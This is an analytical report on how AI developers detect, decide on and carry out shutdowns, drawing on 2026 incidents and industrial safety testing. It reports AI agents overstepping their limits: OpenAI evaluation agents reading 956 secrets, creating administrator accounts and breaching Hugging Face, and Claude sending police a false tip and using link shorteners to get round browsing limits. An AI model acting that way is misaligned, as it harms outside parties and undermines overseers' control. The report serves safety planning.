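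The first stops came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July, and the agents kept working in the meantime. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which responders did not delete until 00:55 the following morning. OpenAI's chronology does not show how much of the interval went to investigating, deciding and operating controls. The company's later rule gives responders half an hour to establish that an alarm is false, and the interval was about eleven times that long.

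OpenAI's responders stopped the runs before they had proof of harm outside the company. Three days earlier, Hugging Face had announced its break-in, and on 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's investigators did not find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files until 20 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Waiting for proof would have delayed the stop by at least several hours.

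Much of the work also came after the evaluation was stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family. Six days later they found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from some point in its training, still running with little traffic. Nothing suggests that this copy did any harm, but the 23 July report was wrong even though the company was giving the matter its full attention. A shutdown drill could test for the same error if an organiser starts an extra, little-used copy beforehand without telling the people who will search for it.

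OpenAI restarted more cautiously the second time, with network restrictions, extra monitoring and a separate decision for each kind of work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the largest planned training runs of one type were still on hold on 18 August. It cites experts who estimate that the computing used in the investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million. The hold cannot be used to measure recovery from this incident alone, because OpenAI had also concluded that another model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

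OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, and replaying the old records through the new monitor is a sensible way to check. But the replay would test only whether the alarm goes off, not how staff would interpret it. When an alarm went off on 27 June, a person had to decide what it meant.

### The false police tip

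On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on a browsing tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police, whose statement gives dates for most of the steps.

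The test asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited purchases, logins and "anything destructive", but not submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. On the night of 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved killing and sent the police an invented sighting. The message went to spam, and the police never passed it to investigators.

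Anthropic's logs recorded the submission that night. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with the cybersecurity tests and reaching lower-risk ones, such as this one, last. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and ended the test the same day. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic said it notified them as soon as it had finished its technical review, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

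Reading the riskiest transcripts first is a reasonable use of limited staff, but it means that how soon staff notice a problem depends on how risky the test seemed beforehand. Here, a test that looked harmless reached a murder inquiry. Other submissions continued while the tip lay unread. Novaknown cites reports that Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government form, 19 of them in August. Those may have come from a different test, so an earlier discovery in Philadelphia might not have prevented them.

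Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and it intends to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This partial restriction extends well beyond the test that failed, but it applies only to evaluations, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that some of the behaviour occurred in internal use. Before restoring access, the company can test the monitoring by placing forbidden actions in simulated runs and measuring how many it catches and how quickly.

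### Where the time went

The table sets the three cases side by side.

| Step | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, May to July | Anthropic, July to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two days or less after Fable 5's release, by Amazon | Late May by one team; 27 June, 5 July and 19 July by responders | 72 days |
| Decide | By the evening of 12 June, after hours of dispute | 27 June, to continue; 19 July, to stop | Same day |
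| Carry out | At most about five hours, if engineers waited for the letter | From 19 July, with further measures until 25 July | Same day |
| Confirm | No published time | Reported on 23 July; a missed copy found on 29 July | No published time |
| Restore | 1 July | Case by case, partly on hold in mid-August | No date; depends on the monitoring |

Noticing and escalating the problems seems to have taken longer than switching the models off. The strongest evidence is the police tip case, in which noticing and escalating took 72 days and switching off took less than a day. In June, an outside company spotted the problem quickly, but at least a large part of the remaining time went into getting the message to Anthropic and arguing about it. Switching off again took less time, unless engineers needed nearly all of the last five hours.

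By OpenAI's figures, 54 days passed between the late-May sighting and the first stops on 19 July, and another ten before the last known copy was stopped. But the choice of late May as the starting point relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI has found no evidence linking some of the agents' activity on 26 May to the Hugging Face break-in, and staff who saw odd behaviour that month could not know which of it would matter. Counting from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access after the repair, noticing took a little over eleven days, hardly longer than the ten days needed to find and stop every known copy. Part of those ten days went into deciding to widen the shutdown, so the mechanical work took less time than that, but the shutdown was still far from immediate.

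So the inference is a rough guide to these three cases if switching off means giving the first effective command, but it is much weaker if switching off means reaching a confirmed stop. A planner who relied on it to rehearse only alarms and phone calls would miss problems like the forgotten checkpoint.

Noticing a problem and escalating it also need different exercises. Nobody had read the transcript of the police tip, so a company with that problem should plant a harmless forbidden action in its logs and count the days until someone reports it. At OpenAI, people had looked at the evidence but not escalated it. An exercise for that would send an ambiguous alert to whoever is on call and track whether it reaches someone with the authority to order a stop. Neither exercise would have helped much in June, when the chief executive knew about the demand within hours and disputed the need for it.

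Slow detection is probably overrepresented in the public record. A company that catches a misbehaving agent in ten minutes has little reason to publish a timeline, whereas one that takes two months may have to explain itself to the police. Incidents that nobody has detected yet are also missing, and including them would raise the average detection time. Three incidents, with no comparison between teams that had and had not rehearsed, are also not enough to measure how much time practice would save.

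Shutting down a model in commercial service may take longer than the two internal cases suggest. OpenAI's responders could end an evaluation without cutting off a hospital or a bank, and Anthropic could end its web test without asking a cloud provider. The June withdrawal had such complications, but it is a single case, and planners would most want to know how long it took at the resellers. These stops also did not involve an opponent. The agents at OpenAI had administrator access to the cluster that ran their test environments, but the company's chronology lists no attempt by them to keep the runs going once responders began to end them.

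## Deciding to stop under time pressure

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert, an explanation for it and no proof of harm, and they advised letting the evaluation run. That advice turned out to be wrong, but staff have to decide before they know the outcome. They can weigh how likely a real danger is, how much harm it could do and how much would be lost by stopping.

### When a stop is worth its price

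Let *C* be the cost of a stop, which the company pays whether or not the alarm is real. Let *H* be the harm that the stop averts if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is. On average the stop averts *p × H*, so it is worth its price when

*p × H > C*, or equivalently *p > C/H*

If a stop costs $10 million and would avert $1 billion of harm, the threshold for stopping is a 1% probability of danger. That cost is plausible, since the experts Forlini cites put the computing for OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million. At a 3% probability of danger, carrying on costs $30 million on average, three times as much as stopping. Just above the threshold, about 99 stops in 100 turn out to be unnecessary, but the company still loses less on average by stopping. This is hard to accept because each unnecessary stop looks like a mistake afterward.

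The size of the harm is usually uncertain. A real danger might have a 90% chance of costing $100 million and a 10% chance of costing $10 billion. The right figure to use for *H* is the average, about $1.09 billion, which gives a threshold of 0.9%. A manager who used only the more likely figure would set the threshold at 10%. The method is impractical for catastrophes. If *H* is a trillion dollars, the threshold is one in 100,000, and nobody on call can tell that probability from one in a million. The company then has to choose in advance which observations will trigger a stop. It also has to count the deaths that stopping could cause as well as those it could prevent, because *C* includes any patients harmed when a hospital loses the model.

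A partial restriction adds a middle course. Suppose that it costs $1 million and averts 60% of the harm.

| Response | Cost | Harm averted if the danger is real | Best choice when the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | None | None | Below 0.17% |
| Partial restriction | $1 million | $600 million | 0.17% to 2.25% |
| Shutdown | $10 million | $1 billion | Above 2.25% |

The shutdown threshold rises from 1% to 2.25% because shutting down costs $9 million more than the restriction and averts only $400 million more in harm. This result depends on the restriction working as well as staff believe. If it averts 10% of the harm instead of 60%, the middle range, where restricting is the best choice, disappears, and the company should go straight from carrying on to shutting down at 1%.

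Waiting reduces the harm that a stop can avert, but it also gives staff time to check whether the alarm is real. If the $1 billion in harm builds up evenly over ten hours, a stop after five hours averts only half of it, and the threshold rises to 2%. Suppose that half an hour of checking clears 60% of false alarms. For an alarm with a 5% chance of being real, the wait adds an average of $2.5 million in harm (5% of $50 million) but saves an average of $5.7 million in unnecessary stops (95% × 60% × $10 million). Checking first is therefore better, even though 5% is well above the 1% threshold, provided that staff stop the system if they have not cleared the alarm within the half hour.

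Stopping at once and investigating first have the same expected cost when the alarm has about an 11% chance of being real. Above that, staff should stop at once and investigate afterwards. This threshold depends heavily on how accurate the investigation is. The 11% figure assumes that investigators never clear a real danger by mistake. If they wrongly clear one in ten, those cases cost the full $1 billion, and the threshold falls to 4%.

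### What people do instead of calculating

Experienced people in emergencies rarely weigh options against each other. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. Most of these decisions took less than a minute. They found signs that the officer had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. In over 80%, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what usually works in it, which Klein and colleagues called recognition-primed decision making.

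Recognition includes noticing when something does not fit. One officer led a crew into a burning house and hosed what looked like the main fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. The officer ordered everyone out without knowing why. The main fire was actually in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of the order.

The study relied on the officers' memories and examined how they made decisions, without judging whether the decisions were good. Its most useful case for AI is an exception to the pattern, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. The local firefighters had no experience with a fire on that scale, and at first nobody was clearly in command. They made roughly 59% of their decisions there by conscious deliberation, almost always in a group. All nine of the study's decisions that took longer than five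 minutes came from that fire.

A team facing a new kind of AI incident is in the same position as those firefighters. With no earlier shutdowns to draw on, it will either decide slowly or decide quickly and match the event to the wrong thing. The 27 June alert, for example, was for a port sweep, in which a program scans machines for open connections, and OpenAI's responders may have matched it too readily to the hacking test behind it. Exercises can supply some of the missing experience. They do this best when the scenarios vary, as pilot trainers who use surprise have found, because a team that has practised only one emergency may mistake others for it.

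Pressure makes the problem worse by pushing people towards habit. In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton drew on research about individuals, groups and organisations to propose that people under threat take in less information, fall back on well-learned responses and concentrate control in fewer hands. They called this pattern threat rigidity. It can help when the threat is familiar and the habit suits it, but it does damage when the situation calls for something new. They built the theory from other people's studies, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect in an AI company, though the same tendency probably exists there. Software engineers' strongest habit in a crisis is to get the service running again, which is what OpenAI's responders did, quickly and competently, on 5 July.

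People also persist with a plan when the evidence no longer supports it. In a 1976 experiment by Staw, business students divided research money between parts of an imaginary company. Students who learned that their own earlier choice had gone badly then gave it more money than students who had inherited the same bad choice from someone else. Sharon Beder describes a larger example in an article that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes in its course material on human error. Rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters showed damage after three of five flights in 1984 and eight of nine in 1985. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, managers came to accept the damage as a tolerable risk. The seals played a major role in the loss of Challenger in January 1986.

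This finding transfers to AI better than Klein's, since it does not depend on anyone having seen the event before. Odd behaviour that has not yet done harm is the kind that staff learn to tolerate. Results obtained with imaginary money are weak evidence of how strong the pull to continue would be with a real product. Even so, the person who decides on a stop should not be the one who launched the run or approved the release, since this precaution is easy to take.

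Repeated false alarms have a similar effect. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, students responded to alarms while doing another task. Most responded about as often as the alarms were true, so if half were true, they answered roughly half. If only 1% of alarms were true, staff with this habit would act on one in a hundred, when a 1% threshold would require them to act on all of them.

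The NRC's course material describes a case in which staff distrusted an alarm. In November 1992, a radiation monitor flashed red while a medical team was trying to insert a radioactive source into the last of five tubes in an 82-year-old patient. A physician and three technologists knew about the alarm but believed the monitor was faulty. They reset it and sent the patient back to a nursing home without using the portable meter they had. The source stayed inside her for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the NRC's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause. A reading from the portable meter would probably have shown at once that the alarm was real. For each serious alarm on an AI system, the instructions should name a quick check that does not rely on the monitor that raised it.

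### How long a correct diagnosis takes

Nuclear engineers have tried to estimate how long people need to understand an emergency. The best-known figures come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook. These are its standard estimates for a control-room crew facing a single abnormal event.

| Time since the alarm | Chance that the crew has still not diagnosed the event |
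|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |

The numbers are less reliable than they look. *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability* (Jung, Kim and Park, 2024) notes that analysts still use them widely, although they rest on expert judgment from more than four decades ago. The handbook gives the last three rows an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. Simulators offer a better basis, and *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) used them to study how long crews take and what mistakes they make.

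The last row does not justify giving an AI team 30 minutes, because reactor crews have instruments built to reveal such events, written procedures and years of training. OpenAI's responders had 22 days between the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, and that time alone was not enough for them to reach the right diagnosis.

A simpler method that the NRC teaches, called SPAR-H, puts those advantages into numbers. It starts from a 1% chance of failing to diagnose an event and multiplies it by a factor for each condition: 10 for little experience, 50 for having no procedure, 2 for high stress. A team facing a new kind of AI incident might have all three, which makes a combined factor *F* of 1,000 and an impossible probability of 1,000%. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the method therefore uses a correction, where *N* is the starting 1%:

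*chance of failure = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = 10 / 10.99, or about 91%*

Extra time divides *F* by ten, which only lowers the result to about 50%. A usable procedure removes the factor of 50 and lowers it to 20%. Analysts devised these multipliers for reactors too, so 91% is not a forecast for any AI company. But if the proportions are roughly right, instructions written beforehand help a team more than a longer deadline does.

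### Settling the decision in advance

An engineer on duty who holds stop authority can shut a system down without waiting for permission. Suppose a shutdown instead needs approval from three executives, each of whom independently has an 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes. The chance that all three answer in that time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. With stop authority, though, a junior employee could cut off millions of customers by mistake. A company can limit that risk by giving the person on duty authority over particular switches and reserving the most drastic ones for executives. Gruetzemacher's scheme for adversarial incidents similarly requires approval from someone more senior for each harsher step. The company also has to promise in writing not to punish honest false alarms, because otherwise the engineer will still wait until morning to act.

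Written triggers reduce how much judgment the engineer needs. A good trigger names something a person can see, such as an administrator account that no employee created. "Severe misbehaviour" is a poor trigger because the engineer first has to judge whether the behaviour is severe. Developers' published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage extreme risks, often have this weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

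In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also report that developers' frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They add that experts do not agree on the best warning signs, which partly excuses the developers. They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and hold regular exercises to test them. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been drawing up triggers closer to observable events, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

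No list of triggers will include every new kind of event, so a company also needs a default. Under a default to stop, staff who are still unsure at a set time must stop the system, even if they have not diagnosed the problem. Under Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents, staff should likewise be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find its root cause. Reluctant staff can push back that deadline by delaying the declaration, which would be harder to do if the clock started with the alert.

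Engineers can also build the default into equipment. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be designed to need a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. Such a chip would stop without anyone having to decide, but a broken connection would also stop it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a default to stop, which the company adopted in August 2026. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring is mandatory when a model at least as capable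 as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

On 19 July the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about five hours before responders began stopping the runs. An effective pause would have kept the agents from reading the stored secrets and creating the administrator account that afternoon.

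The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. That alert was accurate, because agents really were scanning the network, and the responders had explained it without showing that it was false. A strict reading of the rule would have required them to pause the run, while a loose one would have let them dismiss the alert in a few minutes with "it's the hacking test." OpenAI's published wording does not make clear which reading applies, and the company might not have ranked a port sweep among its most serious alerts anyway. An exercise could test how responders apply the rule by giving them a true alert with an innocent-sounding explanation.

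The rule also leaves some doubt about who decides. Three teams receive the page, and the research team may want to finish a run that the security team wants to pause. OpenAI's technical report says that paged staff may end an experiment, but that the company still has to clarify who may pause activity and who may approve a restart. The most obvious weakness of any default that relies on people is that nobody may respond, and the company is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time.

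Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an hour can pass before anyone orders a pause, and in the earlier example that hour costs $100 million whenever the danger is real. Checking first made sense there only for alarms with less than an 11% chance of being real, or 4% if investigators sometimes mistakenly dismiss a real danger. The most serious alerts may well be more likely than that to be real. For an internal evaluation, it is better to pause at once, investigate for 30 minutes and resume if the alarm proves false. A short pause in a test costs very little, so *C/H* is tiny. The case for checking first is much stronger when the pause would cut off paying customers.

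### False stops, delay and who pays for them

OpenAI eventually wants to automate shutdown for severe problems, and it already does something similar on a small scale. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitoring that automatically stops possibly unauthorised activity by the released model. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, users may then get a chance to review the action before the model continues. Through the API, the task stops without this review. The company warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks. These interruptions seem acceptable when only one task is stopped, because the loss is small and the customer can usually start again.

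Whether to stop a whole service automatically depends on how the harm avoided compares with the cost of false shutdowns. Assume a real emergency occurs once in ten years and an automatic stop acts an hour sooner than people would. If harm builds up at $100 million an hour, the faster stop saves an average of $10 million a year, which is the cost of one false shutdown. A system that shuts the service down by mistake twice a year costs more than the delay it prevents. If harm builds up at $1 billion an hour, the company can afford ten false shutdowns a year. Full automation is easiest to justify where harm builds up faster than people can respond or where a stop affects few customers.

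Customers and staff complain about false stops long before anyone measures the harm that true stops prevented, which creates pressure to make the monitor less sensitive. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* quotes the company on safeguards for an earlier model in internal use. The first version was "deliberately conservative", and OpenAI then tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which it said did not weaken the protection. That may be true, but a company can confirm it only by testing the monitor again after every adjustment.

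Commercial incentives also discourage stops, as RAND's Michael Vermeer argued to Hall, and the threshold formula shows how strong the effect could be. A company pays the whole cost of a stop but bears only part of the harm from not stopping, since much of that harm falls on strangers. If it expects to bear a tenth of the $1 billion, its threshold is $10 million divided by $100 million, or 10%, while the right threshold for society is 1%. If customers who leave during the outage cost it another $10 million in lost business, its threshold rises to 20%. Competitors gain much of that lost business, so society should hardly count it.

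Companies do sometimes stop, which is consistent with the argument. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra*, did not restart its largest run until 28 August. But by then the break-in was public and the company was bearing more of the harm itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A manager feels less of that pressure on the evening of an incident, before anyone outside knows about it. Legal liability can bring the private threshold closer to the public one if managers expect it to apply. For example, a company that expected to pay for half of the harm would stop at 2%.

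## Testing whether the shutdown works when called on

Shutdown switches must work when someone orders a shutdown, even though they may have gone unused for months. Customers complain within the hour if a model's billing software fails, but a fault in the code that revokes their access keys goes unnoticed until someone tries to revoke one. Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves, and their engineers have worked out how often to test such equipment and how much confidence a passed test justifies.

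### How hidden faults build up

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees these tests at major chemical sites. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure can shut the plant down unnecessarily, which is expensive but obvious. A dangerous failure may leave the emergency system unable to stop the plant while the plant still runs normally. Unless automatic diagnostics reveal these hidden faults, the chance that the system is broken grows with time since the last test.

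Two international standards cover such testing, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. Companies that follow them estimate how likely a safety system is to fail when needed and run proof tests to keep that likelihood low. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) explains that a proof test looks for dangerous hidden faults so that a repair can restore the system to as-new condition, or as close to it as is practical.

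Let *λ* be the rate at which hidden faults appear and *τ* the time between tests. If the system works at the start and faults appear at a steady rate, the chance that it is broken after time *t* is

*1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt*

This chance is zero just after a test and climbs to about *λτ* just before the next one. An emergency can come at any moment in between, so what matters is the average, which is half the peak:

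*average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2*

Suppose the stop path, meaning everything between the order to stop and the last stopped copy, develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, so *λ* is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the stop path fails in 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%, of emergencies. With quarterly tests, it fails in 1.25%, because faults appear just as often but each one lasts for a shorter time.

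Green and Bell use the approximation when *λτ* is below about 0.1. The exact figure for yearly tests is 4.8%, so the error is trivial. With 20 years between tests, the formula gives 100% while the true average is 57%, but this error is on the cautious side. The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault, that engineers repair faults at once, that they remember to switch the controls back on afterwards, and that emergencies are unrelated to faults. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the formula can underestimate the risk. For example, the last one is wrong if an intruder disables the shutdown script before doing anything else.

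IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. Both test schedules above would fall in the lowest level, which covers failure probabilities between 1% and 10%. Reaching the next level, below 1%, would take a test about every ten weeks. But the shutdown also depends on an operator pressing the button. For a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. With the one-in-ten figure and quarterly tests, the stop fails about 11% of the time, and testing the switch more often would not bring that below 10%.

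HSE's rule of thumb is to set the test interval at about a tenth of the average time between faults, and also at about a tenth of the time between emergencies. If a fault occurs every ten years on average, the rule suggests a yearly test. A company that expects to need the switch once a year should test it about every five weeks.

### Partial and full tests

Most tests leave something unchecked, and HSE lists several reasons: some components would not survive a test, some cannot be tested while the plant is running, and some tests would expose workers to other hazards. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, add that full tests are costly and often stop production. An AI company has similar reasons to test on a replica, but that test leaves out the cloud resellers and the agents customers have built.

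Suppose that this quarterly test finds 60% of hidden faults, and a full test every two years finds the rest. The average probability of failure is the sum of the two parts:

*0.6 × 0.1 × 0.25/2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 2/2 = 0.75% + 4% = 4.75%*

Brissaud and colleagues' exact formula gives 4.6%. Eight partial tests and one full test over two years are therefore barely better than two full tests. The table shows where extra effort would help most.

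| Test schedule | Average probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Full test every year | 5% |
| Partial test every quarter, full test every two years | 4.75% |
| Partial test every month, full test every two years | 4.25% |
| Partial test every quarter, full test every year | 2.75% |
| Full test every quarter | 1.25% |

Tripling the number of partial tests lowers the risk of failure by half a percentage point, while adding one full test every two years lowers it by two points. If the company never runs a full test, the faults that the partial test misses accumulate, and after ten years there is a 33% chance that at least one is present.

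The 60% is an assumption, but a company can estimate its own figure from its records. Brissaud and colleagues give a worked example of oxygen sensors that get a partial test every three months and a full test every year. The partial tests found 16 faults and the full tests found 35. They estimate that a partial test can detect 42% of faults. This is higher than the share the partial tests actually found, 16 out of 51, because the full test also picks up recent faults that another partial test would have caught.

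Such estimates depend on honest records. Green and Bell recommend recording how testers found the equipment, how they left it, and whether it would have worked in a real emergency. An engineer who updates the list of servers the evening before a drill destroys that evidence, even if the drill goes well. The record should also include how long the system took to respond. Valve Magazine (2017) warns that merely watching a valve move can miss a response too slow to prevent the accident. Likewise, an AI service that stops after 40 minutes has failed its test if the plan allows five.

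### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams for closing the well, stood on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. An automatic "deadman" system would close these blades if the rig lost its power, communications and hydraulic pressure. Either of two control pods, one blue and one yellow, could do this alone.

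Both pods had hidden faults. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) concludes that bad wiring in the blue pod had drained its 27-volt battery before the accident, so the pod could not work. In the yellow pod, the valve that controlled the blades had two electric coils, either of which could open it, but it was miswired so that the coils worked against each other when both had power. The valve still opened, probably because of a second fault. One of the yellow pod's 9-volt batteries was too weak to work in the cold at the seabed, which left one coil unopposed.

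The Board thinks the blades most likely did move that night but failed to seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre between them. The wiring faults therefore probably did not cause the disaster, but they show how a safety system with a complete backup can come to depend on a dead battery.

The rig's crew tested the blowout preventer every week, but not in the way it would have to work in an emergency. The weekly tests could close the blades at low pressure with no pipe in the way. The deadman system closed them at high pressure through a different valve, the one with the wiring fault. US rules did not require tests of this high-pressure function or of the deadman system itself. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that a fault in such a system would go unnoticed until the system was needed and failed.

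Even a test of the whole deadman system could have missed the faults. Each pod contained two small computers, and any one of the four could complete the sequence, so the crew would have seen the blades close even if only one worked. After the accident, investigators triggered the sequence through the yellow pod three times, and the blades closed each time, although the first closure came late. The Board attributes this to the weak battery dying during the first test. The same valve had failed to open in an earlier examination at the surface. The manufacturer's factory procedure tests each computer separately, and the Board found that neither pod's wiring could have passed it.

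An AI company with two ways to stop a model should test each with the other switched off. If engineers block requests at the API and unload the model from the servers in the same drill, users lose access even when one control doesn't work.

The blowout preventer's blades also could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe that the crew used for most of the drilling at Macondo, and inspecting the wiring would not have revealed this. The blades had cut such pipe once, in 2003, but the Board does not accept one success as proof of reliability. The rig had a workaround that used a second, stronger set of blades first, but the deadman system could not perform it. On the day of the accident, the crew happened to be using narrower pipe. An AI shutdown script would have a similar problem if it worked on ten servers but timed out on ten thousand.

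The Board compares these tests with those of an alarm at BP's Texas City refinery, where a process unit was overfilled in 2005 and an explosion followed. Technicians had tested the alarm every six months by pushing up its float with a metal rod. The rod moved the float whether or not it could rise by itself, so the test concealed the defect. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid instead. A team makes the same mistake if it tests its AI monitoring by sending a fake page to the on-call engineer. It could avoid this by planting a forbidden action in a test run to see whether the monitoring detects it.

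### Tests that follow changes

The *λτ/2* formula assumes that faults appear at a steady rate, as they might when a valve corrodes. The stop path of an AI system is more likely to break when somebody changes something. Accidents in older industrial systems give this some support. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses accidents involving control systems, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports from it that changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of 34 incidents, and inadequate specification of 44%. The analysis dates from 1995 and the sample is small, so these shares are weak evidence about AI companies, which probably change their systems far more often than a chemical plant does. Inadequate specification also limits what testing can catch, because a system built to the wrong specification can pass every test written from it.

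If a company releases new software 50 times a year, a *λ* of 0.1 means that one release in 500 breaks the stop path. At 250 releases a year with the same risk in each, *λ* rises to 0.5, and the average failure probability with a full quarterly test rises from 1.25% to about 6%. A company that speeds up its releases therefore makes its emergency shutdown less reliable unless it also tests more often.

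HSE expects plants to check that a safety function still works after a modification, and to repeat the proof test after maintenance. The same rule for an AI service might look like this.

| Change | How it can break the stop path | Test before relying on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Software release | The shutdown script calls a service by its old name | Run the script on a replica of the new release |
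| New data centre | Its servers do not receive the list of revoked keys | Revoke a test key and try it there |
| New reseller | Nobody knows whom to call at night | Call at night and have the reseller withdraw a test model |
| New agent tool | The tool starts jobs that outlive the agent | Stop a test agent in mid-job and watch the job |
| Staff reorganisation | The new on-call engineer lacks permission to use the switch | Ask that engineer to stop a test copy |

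Engineers can automate the first two tests and block any release that fails them. Suppose these automatic checks catch the same 60% of faults as the quarterly test, but before they reach customers. With a full test every two years, the average probability of failure falls only from 4.75% to 4%, because the checks miss the other 40% of faults. Full tests every six months would reduce it to 1%.

Scheduled tests are still necessary because some changes happen without a release to trigger a test. For example, a security certificate may expire, or a reseller's night manager may take another job.

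### How little a few passed drills prove

Suppose a company has run four quarterly drills and the shutdown worked every time. If the true chance of failure in each drill is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is *(1 − p)^n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

After four passes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the shutdown's failure rate is about 53%. A shutdown that fails half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four drills, so the company cannot confidently rule out a failure rate that high. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 consecutive passes, or nearly 15 years of quarterly drills, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

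Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has gone well a few times. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons use the rule of three, a shortcut the statistician James Hanley published in 1983. After *n* cases without a complication, the 95% upper bound on the complication rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation works well for 59 drills but is too high for four, at 75%, so a short series needs the full formula. A company can also choose a lower confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small studies. At 80% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after four passes is still 33%.

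Engineers naturally want to restart the count from zero after repairing the fault behind a failed drill. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. By the standard calculation, one failure raises the number of drills needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 93. If the tenth drill fails, the company then needs 83 more passes, compared with 59 if it restarts the count. If the failure comes after the 34th drill, however, restarting is the stricter rule.

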